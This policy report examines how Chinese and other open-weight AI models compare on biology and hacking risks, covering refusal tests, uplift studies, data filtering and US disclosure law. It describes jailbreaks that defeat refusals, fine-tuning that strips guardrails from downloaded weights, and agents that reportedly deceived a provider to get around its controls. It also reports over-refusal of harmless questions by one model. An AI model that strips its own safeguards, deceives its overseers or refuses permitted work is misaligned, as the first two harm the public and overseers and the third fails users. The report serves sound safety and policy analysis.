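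Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that he anticipated a "Mythos moment" for biology, and potentially a real bioweapon incident, within a year. His forecast may be wrong. There is firmer evidence that violent groups use AI chatbots. Cambridge researchers reported in July that Boko Haram militants had used four American products (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and China's DeepSeek, including to design explosive devices.

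Three kinds of test are relevant, and people often confuse them. A knowledge test measures whether a model's written answers are correct. A refusal test measures whether the model answers dangerous questions at all, correctly or not. An uplift study gives people a task and compares those who have the model with those who have only the internet. Officials are worried about uplift, but very few uplift studies exist because they are slow and expensive.

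### Amodei's account of the DeepSeek test

The best-known claim about a Chinese model and biology comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2025, he said on a podcast that DeepSeek's model had done "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever", according to TMTPost's *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test* (2025). Anthropic's test checked whether models would provide information about biological weapons that people can't easily find through Google or in textbooks. Nerds Chalk's *Anthropic CEO claims DeepSeek AI failed critical bioweapons safety test* reports that Amodei also said current models were not yet "literally dangerous" in this respect, which people who repeat the claim tend to omit.

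Amodei's remarks were mostly about refusal. He doesn't appear to have said how many questions Anthropic asked or how accurate the answers were, so outsiders can't check the result or compare it with later ones. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek and had a policy aim. In its answers to written questions after a House hearing in June 2025, including one in which Representative Haley Stevens raised the test, Anthropic (2025) urged Congress to make CAISI permanent so that it could test foreign as well as American models. Later tests by other organisations support Amodei on refusal, at least for DeepSeek's 2025 models.

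### What the models know

The most recent comparison is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, an American company that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. The report gives results for 13 open-weight models, eight of them Chinese, on four tests from SecureBio, an American biosecurity nonprofit. The expert scores in the table are SecureBio's reference points. On some tests, the experts answered only questions matched to their specialities, which should have raised their scores.

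| Test | Questions | Expert reference | Best Chinese model | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 200 | 33% | Kimi K3: 59.3% | 48.5% |
| Advanced research problems | 96 | 14% | Kimi K3: 47.9% | 37.9% |
| Virology methods | 107 | 21.1% | GLM-5.2: 56.4% | 52% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 100 | 31% | GLM-5.2: 60.7% | 61% |

All 13 models scored higher than the specialists' reference score on the pathogen test. The Chinese models scored well above Beam on general biology, but barely above it on the two tests most closely related to misuse.

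GLM-5.2 got 56.4% of the virology questions right and the experts got 21.1%, but the scoring rule exaggerates the difference. Each question offers between four and ten statements, and an answer counts as right only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Suppose that a question has six statements and that someone judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is then p^6. On that assumption, the experts judged about 77% of statements correctly and GLM-5.2 about 91%.

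Someone with a well-described laboratory problem could therefore probably get better written advice from GLM-5.2 than from a typical specialist. But a beginner might not be able to describe the problem properly, notice when the advice was wrong, or carry it out. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material. Reflection AI also left out the 172 questions that require images, although much troubleshooting begins with looking at something. SecureBio's own *2025 in Review* calls it an open question how scores like these translate into real-world risk.

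Reflection AI did not include the leading closed American models. The nearest substitute is CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, which used general science tests. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90.4%, compared with 90.9% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. CAISI found a slightly wider gap on science olympiad problems, where GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and the two American models about 79%. These tests are weak evidence of whether a model could help make a weapon, but the scores give no reason to think that Chinese models are far behind in the underlying science. Non-Chinese models also perform at expert level. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and at troubleshooting.

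### What the models refuse

The models differ much more in what they refuse. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 questions written by specialists, asking each model every question ten times. A model should refuse 398 of the questions when a member of the public asks them, and should answer the other 144, which are harmless. The researchers counted any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, even if it was wrong.

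Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate on the dangerous questions, at 96.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest, at 5.6%. GLM-5.2 refused 33.4%, Qwen3.7 Max refused between 30% and 50%, and Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each refused less than 30%. Sonnet 4.6 was also more cautious with the harmless questions, answering only 76.3% of them, while most models answered more than 98%.

Some non-Chinese models also scored low. Models from the French company Mistral and Google's closed Gemini 2.5 models refused about 10% of the dangerous questions. The highest refusal rate for an open-weight model from any country was 47.1%, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. At least in this study, whether a developer published the weights and how recent the model was seem to explain much of the difference that people attribute to nationality.

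Reflection AI ran the same questions in the autumn on newer models. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the other ten models, including all eight Chinese ones, refused more than 35.9%. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was also in that group. So an American developer can publish an open-weight model that refuses much more than the Chinese ones do, but not every American developer has done so. These percentages need some caution. The score for gpt-oss-120b was 14 points higher than in the first study although its published weights had presumably not changed, so the difference probably comes from the settings and the graders. (One of Reflection AI's three graders was gpt-oss-120b itself.)

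CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this. The model answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often, and in more detail, than the American ones. As in CAISI's hacking tests, some of the American models' advantage comes from the filters around them. Marshall and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5% within weeks, as its service began using such a filter to block questions before the model answered them.

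Whether a model refuses also depends on how the request is worded. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own hosted service. It blocked every openly harmful request, including biological and chemical ones, but jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Dual-use tasks have legitimate purposes as well as harmful ones, so some of those answers may have been appropriate. The same evaluation put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology.

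Taken together, the tests suggest that the best Chinese models and the best closed American ones differ modestly in ability and greatly in refusal.

### Assessments made in China

Chinese organisations have tested for the same dangers. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, covered biological and chemical risks in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The paper sets red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings. It found that no model had crossed a red line, though some had crossed a yellow line. The tests ask models to find errors in laboratory protocols, and measure what they know about biological and chemical hazards and how often they refuse to share it. The paper's February 2026 update (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes these tests but reports new results only for other risks. The finding that no model had crossed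 a red line therefore dates from July 2025, before DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 existed.

Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, tracks models from 15 developers around the world. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which summarizes results for the third quarter of 2025, reports that the highest biological risk index had risen 38% in a year and the highest chemical risk index had risen 17%. The indices for the GPT and Claude families stayed low even though those models were among the most capable, so the index apparently takes safeguards into account. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving in May 2026, but by August the risk indices had risen severalfold. The indices also cover hacking and loss of control, so biology may not account for most of that rise.

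Chinese developers have published little evidence. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities across hacking, biology and loss of control. The companies may have run such tests privately.

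### Would the help make a difference?

Sceptics argue that a lack of knowledge is not what stops people from making biological weapons. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that evaluators should consider the whole chain of steps, including access to materials, specialised skills and laboratories, as well as the information a model can provide. Even a perfect explanation of a step doesn't help someone who can't carry it out. Much of the relevant knowledge is already in published papers, so an alarming answer from a model may add nothing new. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* accepts much of this and finds that the existing evaluations are not strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. At the time, question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google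 DeepMind's.

The best experiment so far, a randomised trial published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, gives the sceptics some support. Novices attempted laboratory procedures relevant to virology, some with help from AI models and some without. Marshall and colleagues report that the trial found no statistically significant uplift overall. However, so few people in either group completed the whole sequence that a modest benefit would have been hard to detect, and there were signs that the models helped with individual steps. The models also dated from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

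A newer study by Reflection AI does include a Chinese model, Kimi K3. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical laboratory task involving a dangerous virus. Ten used Kimi K3 and ten used an early version of Beam. Specialists designed the scoring scheme for the plans. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

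Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The study can't really support that conclusion, because no participants worked with the internet alone, so it couldn't measure what either model added, and none did laboratory work. The average is also the wrong measure if the concern is that an occasional amateur could make substantial progress. One person in a group of ten did much better than the rest, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of such high scorers anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. That person may have been unusually able. Reflection AI also had an interest in the outcome, since it was using the study to help justify releasing Beam.

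People who are more worried have two main replies. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that there is a "stark qualitative difference" between getting an answer assembled on request and searching for the pieces, probably without success. If he is right, it matters less that the information is already public. The second reply is based on how American companies treat their own models. Perrigo reports in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company tightened its safeguards in May 2025 after internal tests in which Claude Opus 4 advised novices better than earlier models had. Anthropic judges that Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. If a Chinese open-weight model has similar knowledge, the same reasoning calls for similar safeguards. A former OpenAI researcher who designed such tests asked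 in Lawfare what would happen when a "DeepSeek for bioweapons" became widely available.

The second reply depends on the companies' judgement, which they made as a precaution. Epoch AI thought Anthropic was largely justified, because the tests showed that the danger was plausible and couldn't rule it out. That seems a reasonable basis for asking Chinese developers to take care, but a much weaker one for claiming that their models are already dangerous in this way, as some American officials come close to doing.

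It is also unclear who would benefit most. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, argues that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced groups because running and modifying the largest models takes substantial computing power and skill. An amateur can still use a copy that someone else hosts. Most uplift research has studied novices, but a group with some trained biologists might gain more from good troubleshooting advice.

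A more decisive study would have both novices and trained biologists work in a real laboratory with harmless substitute organisms. It would compare groups using the internet alone, a current Chinese open-weight model with its refusals removed, and the public version of a closed American model. If 5% of people succeed with the internet alone, the study would need roughly 435 people in each group to detect a doubling to 10% by the usual statistical standards. Counting progress on individual steps would reduce that number but give a less direct answer.

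Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab would be a natural place for such a trial, though there is no sign yet that it plans to include Chinese models.

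## Can guardrails hold in a model that anyone can download?

At present, guardrails mostly can't hold in a model that anyone can download. When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up every protection that depends on the developer running the model, and users can remove the refusals trained into it. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to last longer. The evidence for this is good in biology, though it comes only from small models. For hacking, the best public evidence is one Chinese company's test of its own model, where the effect was modest.

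### The layers of protection

Developers can protect a model against misuse at five points, starting with the training data. They select the text, code and practice tasks that the model learns from, so leaving out material on writing exploits should make the model worse at writing them.

Refusal training comes later. The developer shows the model many examples of harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of what it has already learned in place.

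Filters are separate programs, often small AI models, that check a request before the main model receives it or an answer before the user sees it. They can block an answer that the main model would have given. The developer can update them within hours of learning about a new jailbreak.

A provider can check who is using its model and monitor what they ask for over time. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. An attacker can split an attack into steps that each look innocent, and a provider that monitors the whole series is more likely to notice than a filter that checks a single request.

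Finally, the developer can withdraw access by closing an account, disabling a feature or taking the model offline.

| Layer | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of training data | Limits what the model can do | Survives until someone trains the missing ability back in |
| Refusal training | Works, though some jailbreaks get past it | Present at first, but users can remove it |
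| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs and updates them | Lost, unless whoever runs the copy adds new ones |
| Account checks and monitoring | The developer can see who does what | Lost to the developer |
| Withdrawal of access | Possible at any time | Impossible |

Many people use open-weight models through a cloud company instead of on their own machines, and that company can add filters and check its customers. These measures offer some protection against amateurs, but none against a group with its own servers or a host that sells to criminals. Governments could also ask hosting companies, some of which are American, for some of the guardrails they now ask Chinese developers for.

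Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do and whether it runs in an isolated environment. Such controls can help a company avoid accidents with its own agents, but they do little to prevent deliberate misuse, because an attacker who runs a downloaded model also sets the permissions.

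### Why further training can undo refusals

A model gets its abilities from long, expensive training that shapes nearly all of its parameters. Refusal training is short by comparison and makes small adjustments to the same parameters. Someone with the weights can adjust them again by continuing the training with examples of different behaviour. This costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did, because the model already has its abilities in areas such as biology and programming.

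Fine-tuning can also weaken guardrails by accident. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that even training on ordinary, harmless data could weaken a model's refusals. A hospital or bank that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents may therefore end up with weaker guardrails than the original model had.

The problem persists in newer models. Lawfare cites research from May 2026 in which researchers could still quickly remove safeguards from open-weight models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, from December 2025, called such guardrails "trivial to remove" and criticised DeepSeek for releasing its V3.2 model without any published sign of safety testing. Transformer also considered V3.2 probably not capable enough to be dangerous. That was reasonable at the time, but it would be hard to say the same of GLM-5.3, given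 its hacking ability.

One way to make refusals harder to remove is to simulate attacks during training and adjust the model so that the attacks fail. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of hostile training (a step is one round of adjustment to the parameters). Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this and similar work in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes in how they ran an attack could defeat safeguards that had looked durable. Such safeguards have to withstand attacks their designers didn't think of, and attackers can try as many times as they like in private.

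### Why a release is permanent

A developer that deletes its page for a model can't delete the copies other people have made. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that people discovered after its release could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but it still circulates widely. UK AISI has warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from the growing hacking ability of open models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

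If someone finds a new jailbreak for a hosted model, the developer can fix it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but attackers will keep the old one.

Publishing a model's weights also makes testing before release harder. People keep finding ways to get more out of existing models, for instance by building better software around them, as the attacker in South Korea did with ARTEX. Before publishing weights, a developer therefore has to judge both what the model can do now and what others might get it to do a year later. A developer who only offers a hosted model can wait to see what people get it to do.

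A developer can usefully test its own model by attacking it before release. Before publishing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that this version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. For an open-weight model, this kind of test is much more informative than a refusal rate. But it depends on how hard the developer tries, and a developer that wants to publish has a reason not to try very hard.

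### Leaving the dangerous material out

If refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the underlying ability, the obvious alternative is to keep the model from learning it. The best public experiment on this is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological threats. They then attacked the models by training them on the kind of text they had removed.

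The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens of text. Earlier safeguards added at the end of training had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps. On this evidence, filtering is more than ten times as durable as the alternatives, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

There are two serious limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool, so a person who knew what to look for could find the right papers and get help understanding them. The models were also very small. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many, and larger models may be better at inferring the removed information from what remains. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment at that size.

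Filtering also probably works better for biology than for hacking. Much of the relevant biology consists of specific facts and methods that a model is unlikely to work out from a general textbook. An exploit is a computer program, and writing one takes skills that any good programming model needs, such as reading unfamiliar code and spotting errors in it. Filtering out tutorials on exploits would leave those skills in place, and removing the skills too would ruin the product.

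### What Moonshot removed, and how much it mattered

In October and November 2026, three of China's largest AI developers announced that they had reduced the offensive hacking ability of their new models. Moonshot was the first, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and is the only one to have given figures showing the effect.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. As post-training increased, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data used midway through training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

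The company tested the cuts on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the model chose. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the version meant for release solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. So the further training added about 57 points, and the cuts removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth.

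The difference looks smaller still for an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose that every task is equally hard and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The released model, which succeeds within three attempts 81% of the time, would then have about a 43% chance on each attempt, compared with about 54% for the uncut version. It would need between four and five attempts to match the uncut version's success rate over three. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and a model may fail at the same ones every time, so this calculation probably understates the benefit of the cuts, but a patient attacker would still lose fairly little.

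Moonshot argues that K3.1 Pro doesn't go beyond what people can already get. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot places K3.1 Pro behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which people can already download, scored 85.7% on the same test. If Moonshot is right, publishing K3.1 Pro adds little to what hackers already have.

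But the closed models in this comparison have filters and monitoring, so a downloaded Kimi could still be the best tool available to a criminal. To limit misuse, a rule like Moonshot's should compare a model with what people can use without supervision.

The 81% figure is also weak evidence of how the model would do on harder targets. V4.1-Flash scored above 81% on Moonshot's test but succeeded on none of the tasks in Anthropic's internal benchmark. Moonshot's test appears to be much easier, perhaps because the model gets a hint about a flaw that someone else has already found.

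### Tencent and Alibaba

Tencent announced Hy4 on 4 November. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, the company filtered out training material on exploit development, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), and limited the cybersecurity data to "defensive" content. Tencent (2026) promised to publish system cards (documents describing a model's abilities and risks) along with the weights. News reports of the release give no figure for how much ability the filtering removed.

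Alibaba made similar cuts in Qwen4-Max, released on 16 November. It kept data on finding, checking and repairing flaws and removed data meant to improve attacks. Alibaba's own experts concluded that the model had become substantially better at defence and significantly safer against offensive use, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026). Alibaba also added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. La Opinión's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA con nuevas barreras de seguridad* notes that all the published safety results come from Alibaba's internal tests.

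There appear to be no published outside tests of the cuts in these three models. Hy4 would be the easiest to check, since Tencent published its weights on 20 November, as TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reports. A tester could measure its hacking ability, train it on the kind of material Tencent left out, and measure again. If the ability came back after a few hours of cheap training, the filtering would have achieved little. If it took weeks and a lot of expert data, other developers would have a good reason to copy Tencent's filtering.

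Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, considers this kind of removal a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but "not perfect". Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) reports that the South China Morning Post doubted the cuts would last in models that anyone with enough equipment can modify. Both views are consistent with the research. Removal makes misuse harder, but nobody has measured how much harder for models of this size.

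Training a model on less material about reverse engineering and penetration testing may hurt defenders. Security staff use reverse engineering to study malicious software and penetration testing to find weak points before an attacker does, and the model might accept such work but do it badly. Alibaba's claim that its model got better at defence suggests that developers can separate defensive from offensive skills to some extent, but it needs outside testing as much as the claim about attacks does.

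### The case for publishing the weights

Supporters of open models make a safety argument as well as an economic one. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the House science committee in June 2023 that openness prevents "black box" systems and makes companies more accountable. His company's business depends on open models, but events since then partly support him. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers because Z.ai had published it, and much of the public evidence on what Chinese models can do exists because developers published them. The American requests for stronger guardrails and more transparency can therefore conflict, since Qwen4-Max is harder to misuse because it can't be downloaded, but also harder for outsiders to examine.

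Moonshot argues that open models help defenders by letting more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more concerned with who holds power. He told Hall he doubted American restrictions could stop capable models from spreading, asked "What's the alternative?", and questioned whether a few companies should control the most powerful systems.

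The reply on inspection is fairly strong. A developer can share weights with selected testers without publishing them, and published weights don't reveal the training data. Inspection also helps less when nobody can fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Whether an open release helps defenders depends on timing. It reaches attackers and defenders on the same day, and many defenders take months to install a fix. Giving defenders the model first would keep most of the benefit Moonshot describes, as long as more than a few large companies get early access.

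Stoica's point about spread is persuasive against restricting only American developers, but less so against asking the leading developers in both countries to hold back, because few companies can train a model at this level. Any one of them could still undo the others' restraint with a single release. His worry about concentration is harder to answer. If every developer withheld its best model, hospitals, universities and small countries would depend on a few American and Chinese companies, which could raise prices, refuse legitimate work or cut them off.

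The case for openness seems strong for most models, including many that are only slightly behind the best. It is much weaker for a model that would give criminals a clearly better tool than they have now, because the developer couldn't correct a mistake.

### What an open-weight developer can be asked to do

A request to "add guardrails" is too vague to be of much use. A developer could comply by training a model to refuse more, but users could remove the refusals by modifying their copies. Four other requests would make more of a difference, and Chinese companies have already tried versions of each.

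The first is to remove dangerous abilities before release, as Moonshot and Tencent have tried to do. Of the four, only this one lets the developer publish its best model immediately. To be of much use, it should come with a test of how easily others can restore those abilities.

A developer can also delay releasing a model's weights. Z.ai spent the two weeks before it published GLM-5.3's weights testing the model with vetted security partners, and Ding and Anderson report that the company warned organisations about flaws in their systems. That is useful, but two weeks is a short time to repair much software. Waiting until a goal is met, such as fixing the most serious flaws the model finds, would make more sense than waiting a fixed number of days.

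A developer can go further by releasing a model in stages. It can first offer the model through its own service, watch how people misuse it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. Tencent published Hy4's weights 16 days after announcing the model, and Moonshot planned a gap of about 12 days for K3.1 Pro. Neither gap seems long enough to learn much about misuse, and it is unclear whether either company would have withheld the weights if it had found a problem.

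The last option is to withhold the weights. Alibaba did this with Qwen4-Max and plans to offer smaller versions of the series, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy also allows it to withhold its most capable models. Withholding the weights keeps all five layers of protection available but gives up most of the benefits that Delangue and Stoica describe. A company may also have commercial reasons for doing it.

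All four options apply only to future models. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify the model with almost no conditions. Copies already downloaded will keep working whatever Z.ai or the Chinese government decides.

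## What transparency is demanded, and can American law compel it?

American law currently does very little to make Chinese developers disclose how they test their models. A member of Congress has sent three of them a detailed list of questions, which they are not required to answer. California and New York have disclosure laws that could in principle cover foreign companies, but only for models trained with an enormous amount of computing, and most Chinese models probably fall below that threshold. Federal measures so far mainly affect Americans who use Chinese models.

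### Ro Khanna's letters

The most detailed public request comes from Ro Khanna, a California congressman and the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. In a letter that Targeted News Service dates to 28 September 2026, he put questions to the chief executives of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* reports that he wanted to know:

- whether they are building, or intend to build, AI that can repeatedly improve itself, and how people would keep control of it;
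- their plans and timelines for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) and for superintelligence, in the older sense of AI far more capable than people;
- whether they are developing "kill switches" that could disable a very advanced system if people lost control of it;
- how they test models before release, including whether they do it on computers cut off from outside networks and whether they check for dangerous biological capabilities;
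- whether they would join US-China technical groups on verifying a future treaty, and whether they would allow independent inspections.

Most of these questions are about losing control of future systems, and only those about testing bear directly on the misuse that worries Bessent. A kill switch would not affect downloaded copies. Khanna did not write to Z.ai, although its GLM-5.3 was the most capable at hacking of the open-weight models CAISI had tested.

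This was Khanna's second request to the three companies. In the first, he asked them to join American labs in a commitment to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow development until safeguards caught up. None responded by his deadline of 22 September. In the new letter he conceded that they were unlikely to answer in full. He said he wanted to shame them and start a debate about safety among Chinese companies, according to VirasoroVirtual's *Ro Khanna pide un tratado entre EE.UU. y China* (2026), which summarises an interview he gave to The Verge. As of early December, none of the three appears to have replied publicly.

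Their silence isn't evidence that they lack safeguards or tests. The letter also accused them of involvement in human rights abuses, censorship, support for the Chinese military and illicit distillation, which can't have encouraged them to cooperate. Some of their staff also object to the underlying idea. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that a DeepSeek engineer who worked on the V4.1 models rejected calls to slow down because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

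Khanna wrote as a member of the minority party, who cannot issue subpoenas on his own. That may change in January, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes their plans to investigate technology companies. If the House renews the select committee and Khanna becomes its chairman, he could demand records from American companies that use Chinese models, and perhaps from Alibaba's American offices. He would still have no practical way to make DeepSeek hand over documents held in Hangzhou.

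Other Democrats have gone to the president instead. On 23 September, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they wanted the talks to cover testing standards, model monitoring, and technical ways to check that both sides comply. Such an agreement could bind Chinese developers through their own government, which no American law can do.

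### What California and New York require

The American laws that come closest to a general duty to disclose safety tests are California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California statute, and the law firm Wiley describes the final New York version in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's lawmakers copied much of California's wording, so the laws differ mainly in how quickly developers must report incidents and what they must reveal about their owners.

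| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates | Also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
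| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The penalty figures come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, which notes that New York originally set its penalties ten times higher.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must add summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found, and how far outside testers took part. They must also publish a framework explaining how they decide that a model is dangerous and what they do about it. In California these duties clearly extend to open-weight releases, because the statute defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to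 modify or copy.

Neither law sets a minimum level of safety. A developer chooses its own thresholds and must then follow what it publishes, so a company could comply with a fairly undemanding framework. Developers can also redact trade secrets and anything whose release would harm security. California keeps incident reports out of public records and will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027.

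The definition of a critical incident is narrow. In California it covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event of certain kinds. It also covers loss of control of a model or theft of its weights, if someone is hurt, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The attacks on South Korean banks would almost certainly not have qualified, since the known harm was stolen data. The Hugging Face breach probably wouldn't have either, unless the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. So a Chinese company that obeyed both laws might never have to report the kinds of incident that prompted the diplomacy.

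New York also requires large frontier developers that are privately held to file a statement naming everyone who owns, or in the past five years has owned, 5% or more of the company. The House committees that investigated Chinese models say that state investment funds and state-owned shareholders support leading Chinese developers. A Chinese start-up's statement would show which of these investors, if any, held stakes that large.

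### Would the laws cover Chinese models?

The threshold of 10^26 operations refers to the total arithmetic that goes into training a model. A standard rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) are used to make the prediction, and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Most of the leading Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model, so the formula counts only the parameters in that part, called active parameters.

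DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took an estimated 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about one-thirtieth of the threshold.

The same calculation for the newest models takes some guesswork, because their active parameters and training data are harder to establish than their total size. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in late November 2026, building on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and plans a GLM-5.5 with about 3 trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The estimates below assume that the newer models use the same share of their parameters for each token as DeepSeek-V3 (5.5%) and are trained on about twice as many tokens (30 trillion).

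| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| GLM-5.4 | 750 billion | 41 billion (assumed) | 30 trillion (assumed) | 7.4 × 10^24 | 7% |
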